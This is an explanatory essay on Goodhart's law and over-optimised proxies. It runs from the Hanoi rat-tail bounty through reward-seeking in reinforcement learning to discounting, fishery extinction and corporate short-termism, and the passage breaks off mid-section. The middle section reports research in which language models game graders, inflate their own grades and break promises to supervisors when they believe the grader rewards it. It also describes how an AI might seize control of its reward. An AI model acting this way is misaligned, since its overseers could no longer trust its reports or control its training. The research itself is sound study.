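# Short-term reward, over-optimised measures and the long-run future

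## The claim and the steps of the argument

People, organisations and AI systems are often rewarded for results that can be measured soon, and those results are only part of what matters. A salesman earns commission on this month's sales. A school is judged by its pupils' test scores, and engineers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and strengthening whatever produced the high scores. Economists, social scientists and, more recently, researchers in AI safety (the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it) have asked what happens when the pressure to score well becomes very strong. One answer is that this pressure damages the long-run future and could end in catastrophe. Getting from commissions and test scores to that conclusion takes several steps.

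### A bounty on rats

In 1902 the French administration of Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague. Rats had filled the city's new sewers, and researchers had recently traced the spread of plague to the fleas that rats carry, so the officials paid for dead rats. On the American radio programme Freakonomics, the historian Michael Vann read some of the daily figures he had found in the French colonial archives, including 7,442 rats killed on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June. According to *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, and the officials began to accept tails instead, offering everyone in the city one cent for each.

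People turned in thousands of tails, but then live rats without tails were seen. A person could cut off a rat's tail, collect the one-cent bounty, and release the rat to breed. Just outside the city limits, a health official found a farm where villagers were raising rats for the bounty. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region, Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview about his book of the same name.

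The rat example illustrates most of the terms the argument needs. The cent was the *reward*, a signal or payoff that makes the behaviour it follows more likely, in a person, an organisation or a machine. The *goal*, what the officials cared about, was fewer rats and ultimately less plague. Tails were the *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal that is used as the basis for reward or selection. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process searches for, selects or trains whatever scores highest on the proxy. A whole city offered cash exerts far more of it than a few hired catchers, because far more people are looking for an easy way to produce a tail. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the search raises the proxy past the point where further gains harm the goal.

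The damage the bounty did is harder to establish. Vann told Saigoneer, in *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, that the French were furious to find that their money was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi". He is probably right that they were furious, but the increase is uncertain because, as John and colleagues point out, a continuous census of the rats was not feasible. John and colleagues also say that the population surged when the scheme closed and people released their worthless rats. Freakonomics gives that ending to a different story, about a British bounty on cobras in Delhi, so it may have been carried over from one story to the other. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which classifies failures of this kind, describes even the cobra affair as only "supposed". The argument needs only the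 tailless rats and the farm from Hanoi, and both come from Vann's own account.

### Regulator, goal, agent, proxy

John and colleagues think that the same thing happens in brains, firms, markets and mating birds, and they describe it in four terms. A *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a *goal* by giving feedback to others. The *agents* receive that feedback, and the *proxy* is an output or property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and the people bringing in tails were the agents.

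In a person, the regulator is the brain circuitry that ranks possible actions, the goal is the person's wellbeing, the proxy is the dopamine signal that stands in for value, and the agents are the neural representations of actions that compete for attention. An addictive drug raises the dopamine signal directly, so it strengthens drug-taking whatever its effect on wellbeing. In a firm, management wants profit and rewards its employees on performance indicators or quarterly returns. In a trained machine, the regulator is the learning architecture, the proxy is the objective function (the formula that scores each result), and the agents are the candidate strategies that training selects from.

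This stretches the word "agent", which elsewhere usually means the whole person, firm or machine and not a strategy inside it. The stretch is useful because a strategy cannot intend to cheat. If a process tries many strategies and keeps the high scorers, and some easy strategy scores well without serving the goal, the process will eventually select it. The rat farmers knew exactly what they were doing, but the same thing can happen without anyone intending it.

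John and colleagues argue that rewarding the goal itself is often very difficult or impossible. A regulator cannot observe most goals directly. Even with a perfect rat census, the city would not have known whose work had reduced the number of rats. A regulator also cannot foresee every circumstance in which the proxy and the goal will diverge. Finally, to choose consistently between options, it has to rank them, which in practice means reducing many considerations to one number.

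John and colleagues expect pressure for a proxy to diverge from its goal wherever agents gain or lose by the proxy and can raise it without advancing the goal. More complicated systems should offer more ways to do this, though they concede that nobody has yet tested this rigorously. The pressure "does not guarantee failure". Some proxies are very hard to fake, and others can inflate, as school grades have, and still carry information. By "proxy failure" they mean only that the proxy has drifted from the goal, just as economists use "market failure" without meaning that the market has collapsed.

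### Where the idea comes from

This is usually called *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once somebody uses it as a target. The idea has several originators, who said rather different things.

In a 1975 talk in Sydney on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that the authorities wanted a monetary target because money had moved in step with incomes or inflation, but whichever target they chose soon stopped doing so. One reason, according to the blog post *goodharts law or duck shoving* (2025), was that banks created new instruments that the measure did not count. Goodhart kept the same wording in an article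 on inflation in the euro area (Goodhart 2006). In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said that he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of weightier papers.

Manheim and Garrabrant think the psychologist Donald Campbell arguably made this point first, about social statistics. Campbell argued that the more heavily officials rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The management scholar Steven Kerr stated his own complaint in the title of a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. John and colleagues cite Kerr alongside economists who study how rational employees respond when an employer rewards the wrong thing.

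The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anybody can learn from it about a particular student.

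Goodhart and Strathern describe a measure that stops being informative, and Campbell adds that what it measures also gets worse. A useless statistic is a nuisance and a corrupted school does harm, but neither threatens the long-run future, so the argument needs more premises to show that over-optimised measures could.

### The argument in five steps

1. Agents shaped by reward come to do what raises the reward. For rat catchers this is hardly controversial, since they knew about the cent. A trained machine needs more care. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and it does not follow that the machine ends up with the score as its aim.

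2. The reward depends on effects that are near and measurable, and it leaves out others that matter. Nobody has to be careless for this to happen. It follows from the limits on what a regulator can observe and foresee. It is a matter of degree, though, and where a proxy is tightly bound to the goal there may be little left out.

3. Pushed far enough, gains in what the reward covers come at the expense of what it leaves out. This goes well beyond the claim that something is missing, because the missing part might simply have stayed as it was. There are two reasons to expect a cost. The two things may compete for the same time or money, so that every hour a teacher spends on the test is an hour lost to the rest of the subject. Or the cheapest way to raise the proxy may harm the goal directly, as breeding rats did. How far is "far enough" depends on how the proxy and the goal are related at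 extreme values, and that is a mathematical question.

4. Competition keeps up the pressure and removes those who hold back. A resident of Hanoi who declined, out of public spirit, to breed rats earned less than the neighbour who bred them. He could at least go on living next door; a firm that holds back may go out of business. But competition can also work the other way. John and colleagues argue that selection acting on the regulator itself limits the drift, since a firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things will tend to lose to one that rewards them for the right ones. Much therefore depends on whether the rivals are competing over the goal or over another proxy.

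5. People do not correct the harm in time, and they cannot undo some of it. Hanoi is a poor model for this step. The signs were visible within a few months (a rat with no tail is hard to explain away), and the same officials who saw them controlled the money. The step needs harm that stays out of sight for longer, or people who can see it and lack the power to act. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a scenario of that kind, in which AI systems pursue measurable goals ever more effectively while people gradually lose the ability to correct them.

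A critic can reject any of these steps. Someone might well accept the first three from ordinary experience with targets and still think that markets, voters or regulators generally correct the problem in time. The remaining disagreement would be about how correction works and how fast it happens, not about Goodhart's law.

### Too narrow and too near

A reward can cover the wrong things or stop counting results too soon. Most real bonuses have both faults, which may be why people confuse them, but a change to the Hanoi scheme is enough to show the difference.

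Suppose the city had held back every payment for ten years. The reward would no longer have been short-term, but the city would still have paid for tails, and patient residents would have farmed rats and waited for their money. The reward is too narrow because it does not take live rats into account, and delaying payment does not change that.

Now suppose that inspectors could count every living rat, and that the city paid each district once, according to how few it had at the end of a single week. Tails would be worthless, and anyone who farmed rats would lose money. Residents would have reason to kill the rats within reach, but not to block the pipes through which more would arrive the next year. This reward measures the right thing, but it is too near because most of the consequences come after the week ends.

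Nearness and narrowness are worth separating because they need different remedies, even though a reward that ignores next year could be called narrow for leaving something out. An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it counts consequences when it chooses. Lengthening the horizon helps when the reward is too near. If the reward is too narrow, a longer horizon doesn't help and can make matters worse. The people who defeated the rat bounty looked ahead and invested in rat farms, which a catcher who cared only about today's cent would never have built.

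### Three strengths of conclusion

The weakest conclusion is that pursuing the proxy achieves less than the same effort could have achieved if aimed at the goal. Hanoi's bounty on rat tails is enough to support this, since the city bought thousands of tails from rats that were still alive and could have spent the money on something else.

A stronger conclusion is that things end up worse than if nobody had optimised anything. This needs the third step of the argument, which is hard to establish, as a later bounty shows. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, offered hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig. The wildlife researcher Robert Holtfreter told Freakonomics that there were perhaps 1,000 pigs on the post at the start. A year and a half later hunters had claimed bounties on more than that number, yet his tracking and trapping data suggested that the population had doubled.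 Some of the tails may have come from domestic pigs, though the staff who ran the scheme had no record of it. The scheme may have increased the population, because the post gave hunters waste food from its cafeterias as bait and the pigs ate well on it. But a drought was ending at the same time, which would have meant more food and more pigs even without the bounty. To show that the bounty made things worse, we would need to compare the population with that of the same woods in the same years without a bounty, and nobody has that comparison.

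The strongest conclusion, that the loss is vast and permanent, needs all five steps, and evidence for the weaker conclusions does not necessarily support it. The army ended its bounty after three years, having spent about $125,000, and the French turned to other ways of fighting the plague. A catastrophe would be permanent only if the damage outlasted the scheme that caused it or if nobody could end the scheme.

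## What it means for an agent to pursue reward

The argument begins with the claim that agents shaped by reward come to do what raises the reward. Whether they also *want* reward is a separate question, and much of the alarm about AI systems depends on the answer. "Pursuing reward" can mean at least four things.

Three cases help to distinguish the meanings of "pursuing reward": a salesman on commission, a firm that survived because it was profitable, and a program trained by reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts and receives a number as its reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the program to make whatever it did before a high reward more likely. This repeats, often millions of times. Suppose this program controls a robot that picks up litter, and a trainer presses a button to give it reward whenever a piece goes into the bin.

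### Four readings

The agent may want the reward itself. A salesman like this would be just as happy to collect commission on a sale that never took place, and managers who cared only about the profit figure would invent sales to raise it. If the robot could reach the trainer's button, it would press it and leave the litter on the ground.

The agent may instead want the things that earned reward in the past. A salesman who has closed deals for twenty years may have come to enjoy closing them, and may work just as hard after his employer moves him to a flat salary. A firm that grew rich on one product may keep spending heavily on it long after the profits have disappeared. The robot, in this case, would keep filling the bin even if the button were disconnected.

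Selection doesn't require the agent to want anything. If a company dismisses its weakest sellers every year, the ones who remain will be good at selling, perhaps only because they have trustworthy faces. A bakery may have survived because its founder happened to rent a shop beside what became a busy station. The robot's program may be a long list of situations, each paired with a movement, and training kept the pairs that scored well.

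Finally, an outside observer may find it useful to describe the agent as maximising reward, whatever goes on inside it. In 2016 the computer scientist Rich Sutton, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposed that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one helps somebody understand its behaviour. On this view even a thermostat might have a goal. An economist can predict that the salesman will push whatever pays the most commission, or that the bakery will charge more when its rivals close, without knowing what the salesman or the bakery's owner is thinking.

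More than one of these can be true of the same agent, and they all predict the same behaviour as long as doing the task and getting the reward go together. To tell them apart, somebody has to separate the task from the reward by changing how the salesman is paid or disconnecting the button.

### One number for every goal

Sutton is better known for the *reward hypothesis*, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. This is a claim about how to represent goals, and it leaves open whether any agent wants the reward.

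*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most, if not all, of the intelligent abilities that researchers study in animals and machines. A squirrel that is good at getting food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and cope with other squirrels. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would also need many skills that nobody had rewarded separately. If this is right, a simple reward could produce a very capable system, but we still wouldn't know what that system would try to do once the reward stopped.

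Both claims have critics within the field. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replies directly to Silver and his co-authors, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among its three dogmas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. Some goals don't fit. For example, someone who likes money but would not betray a friend for any sum has no exchange rate between money and loyalty, so no single running total can represent what he cares about. This matters for the second step of the argument because any reward, however carefully designed, will leave out part of such a goal.

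### Turner's objection

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to get. His argument was based on *credit assignment*, the process by which a learning algorithm estimates which of the agent's computations led to a reward and strengthens them. When the robot drops a can in the bin and the trainer presses the button, the active computations concern cans and bins, so the algorithm strengthens those. The robot can become very good at clearing litter without ever representing the button.

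Turner thinks that even if the robot later learned what the button does, it would have no particular reason to press it. Training has never strengthened any tendency to seek out the button, and a robot that aims to clear litter could foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that aims at high reward, because training selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in every training room is the only red object, training favours aiming at red objects just as strongly as aiming at reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything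 often enough to learn how rewarding it is, which real agents don't do. For example, a person who never tries cocaine will not become addicted to it, however rewarding it might be.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between a target state, which an agent steers towards, and a success metric, which is used to score the agent's actions as it learns. For the litter robot, the target state may be a clean street, while the reward is the success metric. If the robot's training ends before it is deployed, the reward has no further influence on it. But people keep learning while they act, so a salesman's commission keeps shaping his habits for as long as he earns it.

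The salesman example also shows a weakness in the objection, because he knew about the commission before he made his first sale. He could already think "this customer will earn me £200", and each sale could strengthen that way of thinking. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are more like him than like the robot. Before reinforcement learning begins, they learn from a great deal of text, some of which is about reward and AI systems that seek it. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked this in 2022, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely. He still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself produce a system that reliably chooses the reward when it must choose between getting the reward and completing the task.

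Others think Turner was wrong from the beginning. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The argument is most convincing for programs that plan. If a program predicts how much reward each action will bring and takes the one with the highest prediction, predicted reward is its target by construction. Turner accepts this for an idealised planner, but doubts that the systems people train resemble one.

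### When training would favour thinking about reward

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, suggests that the answer depends on how varied the training is. Suppose that on a given task a system reasons about how to get reward with probability *p*, and that it scores *S* on average when it does. The rest of the time it relies on skills specific to the task and scores *L*. Its expected reward is then

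*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

A small increase in *p* changes this total in proportion to *S* − *L*, so training pushes *p* upwards as long as reasoning about reward scores better than the specific skills do. But if the system rarely reasons about reward at first, training has few examples to strengthen and *p* rises slowly. The specific skills improve in the meantime, and if *L* catches up with *S* early enough, training stops pushing *p* upwards and the system ends up scoring well while hardly ever reasoning about reward. In the extreme case, it has just memorised a good action for every situation.

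Training on many different tasks can instead favour reward-seeking. Knowing how to stack boxes doesn't help much with writing code, whereas the habit of working out what the grader will reward might help with both. If that habit carries over between tasks and the specific skills do not, every new task strengthens the habit, and beyond some number of tasks it outweighs the specific skills. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more tasks this takes.

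The model makes some strong assumptions, such as that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details too seriously. But if the model is even roughly right, Turner could be correct about a robot that only collects litter and wrong about a language model trained on thousands of kinds of problem.

### Evidence from trained models

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of its language model o3 during training, before any safety training. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this reasoning mentioned rewards, graders and oversight more often as training went on. In tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, the share of attempts in which it said it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also began to search its files for a grader. The increase appeared even where the reasoning had not become longer,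 so it wasn't only a result of the model writing more.

However, what a model writes about reward is weak evidence of its goals. The o3 model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so "to maximise reward" might mean little more than "to do this well". OpenAI cautions that it may be hard to tell whether a model reasons this way because reward is its final goal or because reward serves some other goal.

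A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of o3 saved at different points in the same stage of training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it.

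The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with the leadership's because a model told only what the grader likes might conclude that everyone else likes it too, and comply out of helpfulness. They found a similar trend when the conflict was over something trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code, although the increase was small or uncertain on some of the programming tests.

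This is good evidence that the late version represented its grader and acted on what it believed the grader would reward. A memorised list of actions wouldn't change with the model's beliefs in this way. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks high grades only to protect some other aim. They also studied a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, so we don't know how widely the result holds.

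*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that reward is only one of several things a trained model might pursue. Training keeps whatever patterns of behaviour do well under selection, and several motives could produce such behaviour. An AI system might want high reward over the current *episode*, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. It might care only about the reinforcement of its current action, or it might want its developers to deploy it and be willing to give up reward for that. A salesman might similarly care about his monthly commission, getting credit for this call, or keeping his job. The essay calls all of these motives "fitness-seeking". It distinguishes them from *scheming*, in which a system performs well to gain influence for some further purpose of its own, and from a jumble of habits that happens to score well.

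Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* claims that misbehaviour in current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. That is a plausible reading of the o3 results, but the motives are easier to distinguish in theory than in an actual model, because they often lead to the same action.

### Taking control of the signal

If an agent wants the reward signal itself, the most direct way to get it is to take control of whatever produces it. This is called *wireheading*, after experiments that put wires into animals' brains. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats and gave them a lever that sent a brief current through the electrode. When the electrode was in certain regions of the brain, the rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. Other researchers later found that some hungry rats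 pressed such a lever instead of eating.

The experiment fits two explanations equally well. One is that the rats had only ever wanted the signal, and food had been an indirect way of getting it. On Turner's account, the current strengthened whatever the rat had just done, which was pressing a lever, so the rat pressed it again.

Something similar happens in programs too simple for anyone to credit with desires. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small programs that received reward for keeping a set of simulated needs satisfied, and that also had an easy action which reset those needs. They learned to press the reset and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned them more of the same reward. They had picked up a habit that brought reward quickly, whereas a program that maximised reward would have solved the task. In a further experiment, an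 automated search chose a reward based on how well it served the designer's goal, but the program's learning still collapsed once it had a reset action with no penalty.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers a language model that writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. A nonsensical answer graded 1 earns more than a good but imperfect answer graded honestly, and grades did become inflated in the experiments. Here too, inflation only requires that the model sometimes grades generously and that training reinforces this.

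An agent can wirehead without wanting reward if it stumbles on the shortcut while it is still learning. But an agent that wanted reward and understood where it came from would look for the shortcut even if it had never used it.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment about this choice. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you floated in a tank. Once inside, you would believe it was really happening. A person who valued only the reward of pleasant experience should plug in, since the machine supplies it more reliably than life does. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to actually do things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of it.

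If Nozick is right that people want more than pleasant experience, then people are a counterexample to the idea that learning from reward must produce an agent that wants only reward. Reward has shaped our habits since birth, and we still care about our friends and our work. But refusing to plug in may partly reflect distrust of the machine or attachment to the life we already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Roughly half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's case but doesn't overturn it, because people who cared only about pleasant experience would have had no reason to risk leaving. Addiction shows that people can also come to put reward ahead of their other aims. At most, the human case shows that learning from reward can produce agents with other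 aims, not how often training will do so in machines.

Redwood Research discusses a version of this choice for an AI system, called an "honest test". Developers would give the system real control of its training inside an isolated container and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. If it cared only about reward in the current episode, it should accept, even if the developers then refused to deploy it. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the system might not believe the offer, or it might want to be deployed and understand that accepting would ruin its chances.

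### How much the rest of the argument needs

Most of the later steps in the argument require only selection. A poor proxy can do the same damage whether the agents want a high score, act out of habit or have no desires at all. Showing that trained systems don't desire reward therefore doesn't answer the worry about over-optimised measures.

Such a critic has a much better reply to the claim that a capable AI system would seize control of its own reward and stop people from interfering. The system would have to understand where its reward comes from and pursue it in situations it never encountered in training, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 experiments support part of this, since the late version acted on its beliefs about the grader, but that is very different from trying to take over the grader. The system would also have to care about reward that arrives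 after such a plan has had time to work. If it cares only about an episode that ends in a few minutes, it will probably not have time to take over anything.

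## How a short horizon can sacrifice the future

If Hanoi had paid each district based on its rat count at the end of one week, it would have measured the right thing but stopped measuring too soon. To isolate that fault, imagine an agent whose reward covers everything that matters, so that it neglects things only because they are far in the future. How much of the future this agent will sacrifice depends on how it weighs later rewards against earlier ones.

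### Discounting at a constant rate

A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If *r*ₜ is the reward that arrives *t* steps from now, the whole stream of rewards is worth

*V* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … = Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ.

This is exponential discounting, which is standard in both economics and reinforcement learning. Economists usually quote a discount *rate* instead of a discount factor. A rate of 10% a year corresponds to a factor of 1/1.10, or about 0.91.

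A reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is a rough measure of the agent's horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, so the agent doesn't ignore everything beyond the horizon. But a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so it would have to be more than 23,000 times as large as an immediate reward to matter as much.

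Suppose this agent can choose between two plans. The first gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The second gives 1.01 per step for 1,000 steps and then nothing. The first plan is worth 100 and the second about 101, so the agent chooses the second. It would do so even if the second plan gave only 0.005% more per step than the first. The agent has calculated correctly and may foresee that the rewards will end. With γ = 0.999, the first plan would be worth 1,000 and the second about 639, so the agent would choose the first.

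Discounting future rewards can be justified. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues) explains that an animal in an unstable environment does well to favour food it can get soon, because food that comes later may disappear. If future rewards have a 1% chance of vanishing at each step, an agent that wants the largest expected total should use γ = 0.99. But this justification assumes that the danger comes from outside the agent, whereas in the example above the agent's own choice ends the rewards.

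### Changing one's mind as the reward gets closer

An exponential discounter is at least consistent. If it prefers the larger of two rewards a year in advance, it will still prefer it on the day, because the passage of time shrinks the weight of both rewards in the same proportion. People and animals often behave differently. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, argues that their discounting is naturally *hyperbolic*. In the usual formula, a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* is worth

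*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience.

If *k* = 1 per day, someone offered £100 today or £150 tomorrow values the £100 at 100 and the £150 at 150/2 = 75, so he takes the £100. If he is instead offered £100 in ten days or £150 in eleven, he values them at 100/11 = 9.1 and 150/12 = 12.5, so he chooses to wait for the £150. If he is free to reconsider, he will keep to that plan until one day before the £100 is due, when he values the two equally. After that he will switch to the £100, even though he has learned nothing new.

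Experimenters have found reversals like this many times. In an early study with people, students listened to irritating noise and could choose between a short break immediately and a longer break later. The students chose the short break, but preferred the longer one when the experimenters added 15 seconds to the wait before each. Ainslie acknowledges that some methods fail to produce hyperbolic discounting and that other patterns of choice don't fit the formula. The reversals also may not show that people care too little about the future. Kane and colleagues cite theoretical work in which an agent that tries to maximise long-run reward, but predicts distant events less accurately than near ones, discounts in much the same way.

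Over very long delays, the hyperbolic formula gives a reward more weight than the exponential formula does. With *k* = 1, a reward 1,000 days away has a weight of about 0.001, whereas with γ = 0.99 per day it has a weight of 0.00004. The hyperbolic discounter can still lose the distant reward, because he must resist every nearer temptation before he reaches it. *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* describes how this could happen in a fishery. A planner whose discount rate falls with delay fishes heavily now and intends to let the stock recover later. When that time comes, the high short-term rate applies again, and he has the same reason to put off the recovery.

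Many species, apparently including rats, stay too long at a food source that is running out instead of leaving to find a better one. Kane and colleagues tested rats on tasks of this kind and on a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. A single model with separate terms for immediate and later rewards best explained behaviour in both. For some rats, the discounting of later rewards that the researchers inferred from foraging predicted choices between the two rewards as well as a curve fitted directly to those choices.

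### Fishing a stock to extinction

An agent can also destroy a resource while being consistent. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark studied this possibility for fish and whales. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on competition between boats, but Clark considered a company that owned the whole stock and had no competitors. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes his conclusion that such an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

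Suppose a stock of whales grows by at most 5% a year, while money invested elsewhere earns 10%. If the owner leaves one tonne of whale in the sea, it becomes at most 1.05 tonnes next year, which is worth 1.05/1.10 = 0.95 tonnes to him today, so he does better to catch it now. The same reasoning applies every year, and a tonne left for fifty years is worth about a tenth of a tonne today. An owner who discounts at 2% would value the tonne left in the sea at up to 1.05/1.02 = 1.03 tonnes today, so he has reason to wait.

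The patient owner will still catch some whales, because a stock grows more slowly as it fills its habitat. In the standard model, a stock of size *x* grows by *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*) a year, where *r* is its fastest possible growth rate and *K* is the largest stock the habitat can support. Adding one more unit to the stock therefore adds *r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) to yearly growth. If each unit caught brings the same profit however many are left, the owner reduces the stock until

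*r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) = δ,

where δ is his discount rate. With *r* = 5% and δ = 2%, he keeps the stock at 30% of *K*. The left side can never be greater than *r*, so an owner who discounts at 10% finds no stock worth keeping.

Extinction pays only if the last animals are still worth catching. In most fisheries they are not, because the last fish are hard to find and cost more to catch than they sell for. The condition is most plausible for species that gather in dense schools and remain easy to net when few are left. The result also depends on whether the price rises as the animals become scarce. If the owner expects it to rise by 6% a year, the tonne he leaves in the sea is worth 1.05 × 1.06/1.10 = 1.01, and he will wait after all. The calculation assumes that he earns nothing from living whales, for example through tourism.

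Later work has both narrowed and widened the conditions under which extinction is profitable. Sinn (1982) showed that a similar extinction result disappears under a different assumption about how harvesting works, even for a species that grows very slowly. Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that if a species cannot survive below some minimum number and the stock is already small enough, extinction is the most profitable course for an owner at any discount rate.

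Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn challenged Clark's conclusion in 2007 with data from four fisheries: two tuna, one tiger prawn and one orange roughy. In each, fishing became unprofitable long before the stock ran out. Larger stocks also made fishing cheaper, and at the most profitable stock size boats needed 20 to 30% less effort to land the same catch or a slightly smaller one. The University of Washington said this showed that fishing a stock to extinction would never be profitable, which is far too general a conclusion to draw from four fisheries.

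Clark and two colleagues defended his result in a 2010 paper, *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, and Grafton and his co-authors replied in a comment on it. They argued that nobody can presume extinction is the best strategy, even when a stock grows very slowly and the discount rate is much higher. By then much of the disagreement was about the exponents *a* and *b* in a model where the catch is proportional to *E*ᵃ*x*ᵇ, with *E* as fishing effort and *x* as the stock. Clark showed that extinction is never optimal in this model when *a* + *b* is greater than 1. When the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. Grafton and his colleagues had estimated a sum of exactly 1 for one of the fisheries in their 2007 study. Clark's result is therefore possible, but whether it applies to a particular species depends on measurements.

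What the owner did may not make his descendants any poorer. If he invests the proceeds at 10%, each pound becomes about £117 after fifty years, while a pound's worth of whales growing at 5% would have become about £11. His descendants lose out if he spends the money, if the high return doesn't last, or if they would rather have whales, since no amount of money can reverse extinction.

### Addiction and the timing of rewards

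John and colleagues blame addiction on a misleading dopamine signal. In a published reply, *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) argues instead that addictions are rewarded in the same way as good choices and differ only in their time course. The addict prefers the drug when it is close and prefers to be without it at other times.

On this view, a preference is addictive because it is temporary. Ainslie thinks that if somebody wanted a drug just as much every day of his life, with no regrets before or after, only its eventual harm to evolutionary fitness would distinguish this from an ordinary goal. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had proposed that addicts are rational people who place a low value on the future. Ainslie objects that a person with a consistently short horizon would have no reason to struggle, yet many addicts report trying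 very hard to stop and then giving in while knowing what will follow.

Hyperbolic discounting would explain the struggle, but Ainslie admits that his formula does not predict some sudden cravings. A television programme that shows drugs, for example, can set off a craving without bringing any drugs closer. He suggests that people predict their own behaviour, so a slight appetite makes giving in seem more likely, which increases the appetite further. Some evidence links craving to expected opportunity. Observant Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath reportedly don't crave cigarettes that day.

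If Ainslie is right, an addicted person takes the drug because its reward comes so soon that he prefers it to a larger, later one, and measuring his wellbeing more accurately wouldn't cure him. He would do better to commit himself in advance, while he still prefers the later reward. John and colleagues could reply that the drug's signal is also misleading. A smoker who underestimates the harm to his lungs probably has both problems.

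### Whether companies neglect the long run

Critics of the stock market have long complained that it makes managers put this quarter's earnings ahead of the company's future. The best-known evidence is Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), which surveyed senior finance executives at 401 American companies and interviewed some of them. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value in exchange for smoother earnings. If the company seemed likely to miss its quarterly earnings target, 79.9% said it might cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said it might delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 7.9% said it might change its accounting assumptions.

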